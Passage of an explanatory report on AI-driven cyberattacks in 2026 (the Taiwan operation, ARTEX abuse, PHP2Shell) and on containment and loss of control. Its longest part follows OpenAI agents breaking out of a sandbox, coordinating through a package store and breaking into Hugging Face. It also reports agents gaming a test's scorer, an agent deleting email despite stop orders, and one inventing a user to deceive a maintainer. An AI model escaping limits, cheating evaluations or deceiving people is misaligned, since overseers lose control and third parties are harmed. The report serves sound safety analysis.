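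Dream called the attack "near-autonomous". Its strategy chief, Amir Becker, said in Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* that he had never seen such an autonomous attack on a government. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed the attacks a day after Dream's report but described them as a mix of manual hacking and help from AI agents, according to CNA's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*.

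Two outside experts also emphasised the human role. Cris Thomas, of the code security company Semgrep, told Reuters that a capable operator had chosen the target and set the objective. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, added that people had assembled the system and reportedly persuaded the model that the attack was an authorised test. Dream agrees that building such a system takes careful work. By its account, though, AI came closer to conducting this operation itself than it did in the 2025 campaign. People approved each escalation in 2025, while the agents in the Taiwan operation apparently decided for themselves when to move on to new organisations.

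That comparison and the suspected link to China both depend on Dream, which declined to share its data with Reuters. Dream found that the attackers' internal messages were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, while the stolen data was in the Traditional Chinese that Taiwan uses. The choice of targets also fits China's known interests. But a freelancer could have had the same interests, and an impostor could have planted the messages. Tenable considers a contractor or a patriotic hacker the most likely culprit, with direct state sponsorship a close second. Taiwan's government blamed overseas hackers without naming a country, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). The government issued its first warnings on 20 July, 16 days after Dream says the operation ended.

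A smaller case from the same month involved a Chinese-speaking individual who had paired Hermes Agent with a DeepSeek model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the individual's workspace. The agent scanned for vulnerable systems by itself, but the confirmed successes, data theft from three targets and control of 11 others, came from manual hacking.

### ARTEX and cheap attacks

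Companies often pay for penetration tests, in which specialists attack their systems with permission. In July 2026, a developer using the name Autumn-27 released ARTEX, an open-source tool that automates such tests. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects it to one, such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek. The user sets a target, and a model breaks the job into objectives that the software can check. Planning agents and working agents pursue the objectives, and another agent reports the results. Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

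Attackers had adopted ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration-testing framework, by August. On 13 November, the FBI warned that in some intrusions attackers had gone from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access in under three hours, as Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports. The FBI also said ARTEX let people with little expertise attack many targets at once. The developer had withdrawn the tool on 8 October, saying it was meant only for authorised tests, but copies were already circulating. By late November, the security firm Infrawatch had counted more than 130 variants.

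iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists four campaigns for which investigators have named or arrested suspects, or at least described them.

| Campaign | Who attributes it, and to whom | Targets | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company | Microsoft, to a group aligned with the Chinese state | More than 2,250 customer environments | At least 162 compromised |
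| South Korean banks | CrowdStrike, to a Chinese speaker | Three banks | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
| A gang in South Korea | Police, who arrested seven suspects | More than 90 organisations | About 8.2 million records stolen |
| "Vapor Panda" | CrowdStrike, to a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 organisations in 14 countries | At least nine compromised |

The attempts far outnumber the known successes. In the ConnectWise case, the security company Huntress confirmed the 162 compromises, about 7% of the environments the attackers tried. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* reports only attempted sign-ins at the 2,250 environments, though some coverage describes them all as breached. Vapor Panda's known success rate is under 5%. The true rates may be higher in both cases, since investigators may not have found every victim. A low success rate also matters less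 to an attacker who can easily make thousands of attempts.

The evidence in the banking case is unusually direct because the attacker left folders of prompts, session histories and ARTEX settings open to the public, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*. The files show that a DeepSeek model did most of the work and that the attacker also used Claude Code and Grok. CrowdStrike, which studied the campaign, has only moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money.

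The most prominent suspected case, and one of the least certain, is a breach that the CIA and at least two other US spy agencies discovered in November. It exposed some unclassified information. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), carrying a New York Times report, says that the attackers may have used ARTEX and that investigators suspect China. The CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had confirmed neither the tool nor a culprit, according to ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA’s Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026), so it is too early to count this as an ARTEX attack.

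Check Point, a security company, found ten ARTEX installations that exposed their full databases, which gave it the closest view of what operators do. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) summarises the contents. In one campaign, an operator gave the agents 292 objectives aimed at stealing cryptocurrency. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and produced 230 findings without further instruction. While pursuing a wallet, one agent found credentials for a company's online storage and used them to alter the place from which customers downloaded apps. Nobody had told it to attack the company that way. The altered file was later back in its original state, and Check Point found no sign that the operator profited.

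The operator earned nothing from the campaign. Some agents reported successful thefts because a server had returned "success", even though the operator's wallet was empty. Claude made a similar error in 2025 when it invented findings, and an attacker who leaves agents unsupervised has nobody to catch such errors.

Another operator did better by targeting digital certificates, which let software run on Apple devices as trusted. Over about two weeks, the agents attacked ten shops that deal in them, while the operator mostly asked questions such as "What's the progress?" The agents collected more than 300 certificates, and three passed every check. Check Point estimates that the model cost $700 to $1,500, or about $230 to $500 for each of those three.

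These campaigns are the closest of all to an AI conducting an attack, judged by how few decisions people made. The operator chose the kind of target and the goal, and the agents did most of the rest. This degree of autonomy doesn't require the best models, since DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash models were the most common choice in the ten databases.

Estimates of how widely people use ARTEX are rough. Check Point counted 1,608 live consoles, the control panels from which operators run it. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that another firm, Censys, counted 1,465, but about 650 were in two blocks of identical machines, leaving roughly 815 that looked distinct. Some consoles belong to legitimate testers, and other installations can't be seen from the internet. Only 155 of the hosts Censys found also ran something else the firm classes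 as a threat.

Much of what is known about these attacks comes from attackers' mistakes. Dream found an abandoned archive, CrowdStrike found open folders, and Check Point found unprotected databases. Careful operators don't leave such material exposed, so the known cases probably overrepresent careless operators. That could make agents look less effective than they are when skilled attackers use them.

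It also makes total losses hard to estimate. Investigators have published mainly counts of accounts, records and compromised customers, not sums of money. These counts do not distinguish a stolen personnel file that is worthless from one that exposes an intelligence officer.

### Flaws that models found for defenders

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start by letting selected organisations search their software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview before models of that strength became widely available. This led to a surge in reported flaws. Regardless of how much the model itself contributed to that surge, a report protects users only once a maintainer has confirmed and fixed the flaw and they have installed the fix.

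The two PHP2Shell flaws, which became public in October 2026, tested that whole chain. The flaws let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. They were in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. PHP's security team rated them 9.2 out of 10 for severity, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated them 9.8, according to Pentest-Tools.com's *PHP2Shell*.

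PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying weakness for two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. They did not see it as an immediate danger and debated how to fix it without breaking other software. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

A team at the security firm Calif turned the weakness into working exploits in early August, partly with AI tools supplied under an OpenAI programme and partly with its own expertise, according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. OpenAI and the security firm Wiz later found the flaws independently. Mint's *Decade-old PHP bug puts websites at risk* reports that Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, among other tools. The models helped Wiz's researchers study crashes, refine the exploits and test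 the repairs.

Sagi Tzadik of Wiz said the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one". That is a little too strong, since skilled people worked alongside the models. Still, the maintainers had decided they could wait because the flaw was hard to exploit, and the models made exploiting it much easier. Other projects presumably have long lists of known bugs that somebody dismissed for the same reason.

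Details leaked on 20 October, two days before the planned coordinated release, and PHP's maintainers published the fixes on 21 October. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, had put protections in place about nine hours before the public disclosure, including for non-paying customers. It saw tens of thousands of attempted attacks in the first 45 minutes and millions by the next day. Britain took 32 government services offline, largely as a precaution while staff installed updates.

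Attempted attacks are much easier to count than victims. As of 24 October, the PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack. The US cyber security agency CISA then added both flaws to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. Researchers also recorded attackers running commands on their decoy servers, according to Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*. Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company Dvuln, knew of few breaches at that point but warned that confirmed ones usually surface weeks or months later.

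### Whether defenders gain more

Developers often argue that the same models help defenders at least as much as attackers. Anthropic argued in its 2025 report that the abilities the spies had abused also make Claude crucial for defence. One good reason to believe this is that defenders can search their own source code for flaws before releasing it. Another is that they can fix a flaw once for everyone, whereas an attacker has to break into each target separately.

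PHP2Shell partly supports the argument. Calif had working exploits about eleven weeks before the fix, and the researchers and maintainers seem to have been ahead of the attackers for nearly all of that time. But Amazon's decoys caught attempted attacks about four days before the disclosure, and Amazon could not tell how the attackers had learned of the flaws. The attackers may have found the flaws with their own models, or someone may have leaked the details early.

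Once a flaw is disclosed, defenders' advantage depends on how fast they can patch it. Attackers can compare the old code with the patched code to find the flaw. Ankura's *Malware Activity* describes attackers doing this quickly with a patch for Microsoft's SharePoint in July 2026, when more than 10,000 SharePoint servers were visible online. Check Point said that month that AI had cut the time from disclosure to a working exploit from days to hours, and that some authorities had shortened their patching deadlines for the most critical systems to as little as 12 hours. Check Point sells security products, so it has reason to stress the danger, but the PHP2Shell attacks fit its claim because the first attempts came before a patch was available.

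The FBI's figure of three hours measures the time an attacker needs to gain privileged access once an attack has begun. Both intervals matter because if patching takes a week, a defender has to rely on noticing an intruder, and then has only a few hours to respond. ARTEX's traffic is noisy enough to set off alarms, but the alarms help only if someone is there to act on them.

Access to the best models is a second condition, and safeguards can limit it for both attackers and defenders. One ARTEX operator that Check Point observed switched to more permissive Chinese models after running into Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July, commercial models refused to process the evidence because it looked like an attack. The company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, as AI Central reports. Vetted access for defenders should reduce this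 problem, but a small hospital is less likely to get it than a large software company.

Better models wouldn't have helped defenders much against many of the attacks described here. The agents in Taiwan guessed weak passwords, and those in Check Point's databases often found systems with no password. An organisation can fix these weaknesses without an advanced model, but it needs someone to keep track of its systems and enough staff to look after them. The FBI warns that ARTEX is especially good at finding the places that get least attention, such as supplier portals and old services.

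Systems that nobody can update are the hardest problem. When PHP2Shell became public, 73% of PHP installations were running versions that the maintainers no longer supported. The maintainers published source code fixes for three of those versions, and some distributors packaged repairs, but no unsupported version got an official release. O'Reilly expects attackers to target the unmaintained versions for a long time. Google's VirusTotal service counted more than five million internet addresses running PHP. If the 73% figure applies to them, well over three million had no official update to install.

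So the claim that defenders gain more than attackers is plausible for software that has a well-funded maintainer and updates itself, such as a major browser. It is much weaker for an old web server that nobody has updated in years. A model can find flaws in both, but only attackers are likely to use the ones in the old server.

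## What loss of containment means

Unlike the people behind the ARTEX attacks and the Taiwan operation, who wanted the harm their agents did, nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. Headlines about that incident and others described AI that had "escaped". *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) sorts the events behind these headlines into four kinds. In the first, agents broke through a limit. In the second, people had left a connection open by mistake. In the third, the agent stayed in its sandbox but wrote a file that a program outside later ran. The fourth was a controlled study that measured how often models escaped. Each kind calls for a different response.

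### The parts of containment

Containment is the set of technical limits that operators intend an agent to stay within. Suppose a dental practice uses an agent to tidy up its appointment diary. The model's weights sit on the developer's servers, and the agent's commands run on a virtual computer that the practice rents. Network rules let that computer connect only to the booking system. The agent has a receptionist's credentials, so it can change the diary but can't open patient files. Its instructions permit it to merge duplicate appointments but not to cancel any.

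Without the right credentials, the agent can't open the patient files, whatever text the model produces, but an instruction not to cancel appointments works only if the model follows it. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override* makes the same distinction between a control that prevents an agent from acting and a policy that operators expect it to follow.

An agent's instructions matter because they set out what its access is for. An account that can merge appointments can usually delete them too, so an agent that manages a dental practice's appointments could delete all of them. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes this as available capability that is broader than intended authority.

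It can also be hard to work out where an agent's code runs. In July 2026, Pillar Security published findings about programming agents from Cursor, OpenAI and Google, which Miner summarises. In the attacks, the agent wrote something inside its sandbox, and a trusted program outside later ran it. None of the attacks required breaking the sandbox. At the dental practice, the equivalent would be a diary entry that the practice's own software treats as a command. The commentary in SC Media concludes that the boundary has to include every system that can receive, trust or act on the agent's output, which makes it much larger than the sandbox.

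### Related terms

Loss of containment happens when an agent affects systems or people beyond the limits its operators intended, whether the agent broke those limits or nobody had put them in place. The term describes how far the effects went, not who was at fault. A sandbox escape is a loss of containment in which the agent defeats a working limit. In a scope violation, the agent does something nobody authorised, using access that somebody deliberately gave it.

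Loss of control means that humans can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. Self-exfiltration happens when a model copies its own weights to a place its operators do not control. In autonomous replication, an AI system obtains computing power and keeps copies of itself running without human help. Human misuse is the directed harm discussed in the earlier sections, in which a person chooses the harmful purpose.

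| Event | What it requires | What it can occur without |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of containment | Effects beyond the intended technical limits | Sandbox escape, loss of control, copying of weights, misuse |
| Sandbox escape | A working limit and an agent that defeats it | Loss of control, copying of weights, misuse |
| Scope violation | Deliberately granted access and an act nobody authorised | Loss of containment, loss of control, misuse |
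| Loss of control | Humans who can't reliably direct, constrain or stop the system | Loss of containment, copying of weights, misuse |
| Self-exfiltration | A model that copies its weights to a place outside its operators' control | Sandbox escape (if the storage was open), autonomous replication |
| Autonomous replication | Computing power and copies that keep running without human help | Self-exfiltration (if the weights are already public) |
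| Human misuse | A person with a harmful purpose | All the others |

Self-exfiltration and autonomous replication can each happen without the other. A copy of the weights is a very large file that does nothing until a person or an agent loads it onto suitable chips and keeps them running. Replication requires no theft if the weights are public. For example, an agent built on a DeepSeek model could rent a server and download the model's public weights.

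The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, uses a wider category, "(self-)exfiltration", which covers access to the weights as well as their transfer, whether by human thieves or by the model itself. It also counts AI models among possible "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and industrial spies. The wider category suits a security team, which has to protect the weights against all these threats, but it is less useful for working out what a model did, because it also includes theft by a rival company.

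### From sealed boxes to connected agents

In 1973, Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem" of how to let a program work on private data without letting it pass the data to anyone else. He noted that a program could leak information through channels nobody had built for communication, for instance by varying how busy the computer was in a pattern that another program could observe. OpenAI's agents did something comparable in 2026 when they encoded messages to one another in directory names.

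Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener asked whether people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Later writers considered keeping such a machine in a sealed "box", with a person guarding the only way out. In 2002, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tested this safeguard in text conversations, playing the AI while a volunteer played a gatekeeper determined not to release it. He persuaded the gatekeepers to release him in the first two games. He did not publish the conversations, and a few games with little at stake are poor evidence about real guards. Still, any channel that carries useful answers out of the box can also carry attempts at persuasion.

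In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the most restricted useful design, an "oracle" that only answers questions. They thought it would probably be safer than an AI free to act in the world, but still dangerous.

Developers then gave AI agents command lines, browsers and passwords. Unlike an oracle, which could only answer questions, these agents did not have to persuade a person to give them outside access. The practical problem became choosing which connections to allow and making sure the rest stayed blocked.

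In 2023, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety group, proposed "AI control". They assumed that a capable model might be working against its operators and looked for ways to stay safe anyway, such as having a weaker but more trusted model check its output. Other researchers put more effort into alignment, which means making a system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, the incidents of 2026 revived the old disagreement over these approaches.

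### Why containment is not control

Containment limits how far an agent's effects can reach, while control is people's ability to steer and stop it. People can lose control of an agent even when its containment holds. United Nations University recounts a widely circulated case in which a security researcher at Meta asked an OpenClaw agent to handle an email inbox. According to the researcher, the agent began deleting messages and did not stop when told to. It had permission to use the inbox, so no technical limit had failed.

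An operator can also lose containment of an agent while keeping control of it. For example, a faulty firewall might connect the agent to the internet, but the operator still has control if the agent halts as soon as the operator types a command.

A stop command is useless if nobody knows to give it. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities, and that people can't contain or control what they can't see. The July incident supports this. OpenAI's agents compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, according to the Hindustan Times.

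Loss of containment can lead to loss of control, because operators control agents through computers. An agent that gains administrator rights over those computers may be able to switch off the monitoring or block the command that would stop it. Tight containment can make up for poor control. If an agent ignores every instruction but can reach only one virtual machine, its operator can delete that machine. This is the best argument for working on sandboxes even if nobody knows how to make a model obey reliably.

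### How official bodies define loss of control

In 2025, the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, to assess AI. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) considers control lost once people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. The panel does not call the July incident a loss of control. Its brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, treats the incident as a warning of one possible route to loss of control and gives no probability or date for a severe case.

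The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control much more narrowly, as scenarios in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It treats the misbehaviour of current systems separately, as a reliability problem. It also leaves aside "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop making important decisions themselves.

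The *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel differ on how bad the result has to be to count as loss of control. Rival schools of thought can't explain this difference, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and co-chairs the panel. Both also give nearly the same conditions for loss of control: a system with the necessary capability, a tendency or goal that leads it to use that capability harmfully, and an environment that lets it do so.

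The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* defines loss of control as risks from humans losing the ability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". The UN panel's wording is similar but has "constrain" instead of "modify". A model that resisted retraining but always stopped on command would meet the EU's definition and perhaps not the panel's. An agent that kept getting past its network limits, but that its developer could retrain and switch off at will, would fit the panel's definition better. The EU also refers to a model, while the panel refers to an autonomous AI system, which includes the scaffold and tools.

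METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) treats loss of control as a risk to estimate. METR planned to assess regularly whether the frontier AI industry as a whole poses a significant near-term risk of losing control. METR could judge that risk high in a month with no incidents, or low in a month with several small ones.

Many people use the term more loosely, for single events, so people who agree on the facts of summer 2026 can still disagree about whether anyone lost control of AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in November that "significant loss of control events" were already happening, and cited the OpenAI agents. The Hindustan Times reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026. That is about 340 incidents, but by the standard of the *International AI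 Safety Report* the number was probably zero, because no publicly known agent has stayed beyond everyone's control.

### Four invented cases

A tester tells an agent that it is on a sealed practice network and asks it to break into an imaginary company called Northfield Supplies. A technician forgot a firewall rule, so the network isn't sealed, and the agent guesses a weak password and gets into the systems of a real company with almost the same name. The tester has lost containment because the intended limit was missing. The agent did not escape from a sandbox, because it had no working limit to defeat, and the tester still has control if the agent stops on command.

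If the agent finds genuine customer records, writes in its notes that the company must be real and carries on, this is still a loss of containment without a sandbox escape. But it also reveals a fault in the model, which a new firewall rule will not fix. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents in July, including one in which Claude recognised that a system was real and did not stop.

Another agent has open internet access and is asked to get a software fix accepted. The volunteer who maintains the software is slow to reply, so the agent invents a second user who writes in to praise the fix. This is a scope violation, even though every technical limit worked as intended. Bhushan points out that the technical limits also worked in a similar incident at AISI.

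It is hard to decide what "nobody authorised" means here, because the instructions probably did not mention invented users. One reasonable test is whether the operator would have agreed if the agent had asked. A single lie to a volunteer is not loss of control under any of the official definitions, provided that the operator can still stop and correct the agent. A stronger sandbox would not have prevented the lie. The operator would have to narrow the agent's access, watch what it sends or use a model less inclined to deceive.

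A third agent runs only on its developer's chips, but it gets past the network rules and starts running commands on a hosting company's servers in another country. This is a sandbox escape, and therefore a loss of containment, but not self-exfiltration. Whether the agent has "left" depends on what the word means, because an agent's weights may be in one building and its effects in another.

That ambiguity probably explains an apparent contradiction in an OECD incident database entry, *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches*. The machine-written summary reports that agents escaped containment and breached other companies, but also that no agents left OpenAI's network. Both statements can be true if the first refers to the agents' commands and the second to their weights. In the invented case, the developer still controls the weights, so it can stop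 the agent by shutting down the model. But any program the agent already installed on the hosting company's servers will keep running until someone finds it.

In the last case, a researcher orders an agent to break out of a virtual computer that sits inside a second, stronger sandbox. The agent does so and stays within the outer sandbox. Containment is intact, because the researcher wanted the agent to defeat the inner barrier, even though that barrier was working. If the agent goes on to break out of the outer sandbox, that is a sandbox escape, because the order covered only the virtual computer.

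Suppose instead that a criminal customer gives the order, and the agent breaks out of the developer's sandbox. This is both human misuse and a sandbox escape. It is less clear whether it is also loss of control, because the agent did what the customer wanted and what the developer had tried to prevent. It is not loss of control under the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because the customer still controls the agent and so it is not outside "anyone's" control. The UN panel and the EU refer only to "humans", which leaves open whether control by one criminal is enough to count as human control.

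### The dispute over the word "escape"

Some critics object to the language of escape. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that OpenAI's system did not fail in a technical sense. They say its developers gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak, so harmful shortcuts were the logical way to proceed. They argue that the UN panel shifts blame from the company to the model when it writes that "agent activity" caused a system to fail. They also warn against treating the agents' written notes as evidence of motives, and would rather apply existing corporate liability rules than look for a technical fix.

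Infosecurity Magazine's *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority* makes the same complaint more mildly, arguing that headlines about AI "breaking free" distract from what an agent can reach, what permissions it has and how operators enforce them.

The other side argues that a limit does not contain an agent if it holds only while the agent leaves it alone. A badly configured firewall may cause no trouble for years with ordinary software, which does not search for gaps. But an agent that can't finish its task by the permitted route may search for them, and closing the gap it found does not stop it from looking for another. The UN panel accepts that OpenAI overlooked basic security practices, but it is more worried that current training can produce agents that adopt goals of their own and knowingly violate safety instructions. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack,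 UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel as saying that making such an agent better at planning can strengthen the unwanted behaviour.

Tucker and colleagues are right that a developer remains responsible for what its agents do. But their claim that the system did not fail is hard to sustain, because OpenAI had also built network rules to keep the agents in, and the agents got round them. The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* argues that both common accounts, that the agents "went rogue" and that they "only did what they were rewarded for", are too limited. It also asks why OpenAI ran so many capable agents in an environment that could not hold them.

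A report can blame the operator for a loss of containment and still describe what the agent did. If an agent gets around a barrier and causes harm, the operator is responsible, and also needs to know how the agent behaved before designing the next barrier. "Escape" is a fair word for such a case, but it does not fit well when the operator left the way out open, because it implies that the agent overcame a barrier that was never there.

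## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of July 2026

OpenAI's agents got past several working barriers to reach Hugging Face in July 2026, which makes the incident the clearest known case of a sandbox escape. The agents were taking ExploitGym, the exploit-writing test covered earlier. The behaviour that led to the break-in had begun two months before, in training tasks unrelated to hacking.

### Notes in a package store

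On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that relied on files on Google Drive, which it could not open because it had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent tried to get online through OpenAI's internal package store, which ran on a product called Artifactory and was one of the few things the agent could reach. The attempt failed but left a file in the store.

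Four days later, another agent lacked a file it needed, so it left a note in the store asking any agent with the file to upload it. By 13 May, other agents had found such notes and were adding their own. They could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for the store. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in the store to reach the internet, helped by information from the notes. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, but the activity continued.

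On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used another flaw to make themselves administrators of the store. The next day, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about scanning inside the research network. On-call staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store to exchange messages and reach other machines. They advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

The agents' traffic grew until it caused an outage of the store late on 4 July. Investigators then found an administrator account that agents had set up. The investigators took the store offline, closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt it, which also wiped the message board. They reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

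### The break-in

Just after midnight on 8 July, agents were back on the internet through a different flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did next. OpenAI had invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started a new message board in the rebuilt store. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent each other over 70,000 messages and files.

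The agents divided up the work. One handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others set up mailboxes, and some began to sign their messages cryptographically after one agent accidentally posted under another's name. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task, because the results would help the rest. But the coordination was often messy. Agents overwrote each other's work and built plans on wrong guesses, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal before going ahead. Wijk and colleagues could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

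On 9 July, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI's network. They did not breach Modal's own platform. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal their own credentials. That afternoon, another agent got the servers to run its commands. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one part of Hugging Face's system to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

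About 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 of the servers that Hugging Face uses to process datasets, and took credentials for its cloud accounts, messaging system and source code. They also obtained some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. One agent altered a private repository and proposed a change to the company's code, but nobody accepted the change.

At around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. The attack had already lost its coordinators by then, apparently by luck, so the damage is a poor guide to how far the agents could have gone.

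Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model OpenAI had built for internal use, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The research model was comparable in scale to Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Sol agents repeated the attack on another Hugging Face server and copied rows from private datasets. Sol's involvement matters because OpenAI sells that model to the public, although these agents ran without its cyber classifiers.

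### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion that an autonomous agent system carried out from end to end. The company detected the intrusion with the help of AI that screens its security logs, and used more AI to reconstruct it from over 17,000 recorded events. It found no sign that the attacker had altered public models or datasets. It reported the attack to the police but did not know which model was behind it. It promised that serious alerts would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response.

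OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. At the time, OpenAI's agents were still moving through the company's own systems. On 19 July, OpenAI's staff traced an alert about unusual account activity to ExploitGym, and within six hours they began stopping the runs. By then, agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

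Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said on 28 July that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The statement is consistent with the later report, but it did not mention that a model related to Astra had been involved in compromising OpenAI's own systems.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on another company's service, and it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had taken them. According to the programmer Simon Willison, this is how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry pressed for more information and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided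 journalists' questions two days later. The full account took another five weeks to appear.

### Which terms fit

The mid-May notes were a scope violation, and the internet access on 26 May was a sandbox escape. Another escape followed in July, when an agent ran into OpenAI's network controls and found a way past them. No person chose Hugging Face as a target, so the attack was not human misuse. OpenAI describes no self-exfiltration or autonomous replication.

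It is harder to say whether OpenAI lost control. OpenAI could stop the agents once it knew about them, so the incident falls well short of the definition of loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report*. But OpenAI did not effectively constrain the agents for eleven and a half days after they got back online. This could count as a temporary loss of control under the UN panel's broader wording, though the panel itself does not call it that.

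### What the agents were after

In its first account, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had been "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. In a later timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face also explained the intrusion as an attempt to cheat on the test.

The agents were cheating, but most did not need to steal an answer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a short summary of the joint report, that within four hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the right one for any task. They held back from using this cheat because they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag.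 They then spent much of their effort finding out how the scorer worked and how to get a cheat past it.

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. The model labelled the reasons that appeared in each agent's chain of thought, and an agent could have more than one.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
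|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The AI judged the scorer to be the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts to be the main reason for about 30. OpenAI's first account therefore had some basis but was incomplete. The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers had no time to check the labels carefully and the two leading reasons often overlapped. For example, an agent might seek another agent's records to see how the scorer had handled them.

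Tucker and colleagues' warning about agents' notes matters less here, because the agents' behaviour supports the same conclusion as their notes. If getting the answers had been their only goal, the agents could have submitted the flags they already had, but many carried on for days.

The agents were also wrong about the scorer, which in OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag and not how the agent had obtained it. According to OpenAI's summary, the agents' actions did not improve their scores.

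The difference between the two accounts matters in practice. A developer can protect a test's answers by keeping them off the internet, but that would not have been enough against these agents, which also looked for whatever would judge them.

### Why the agents went so far

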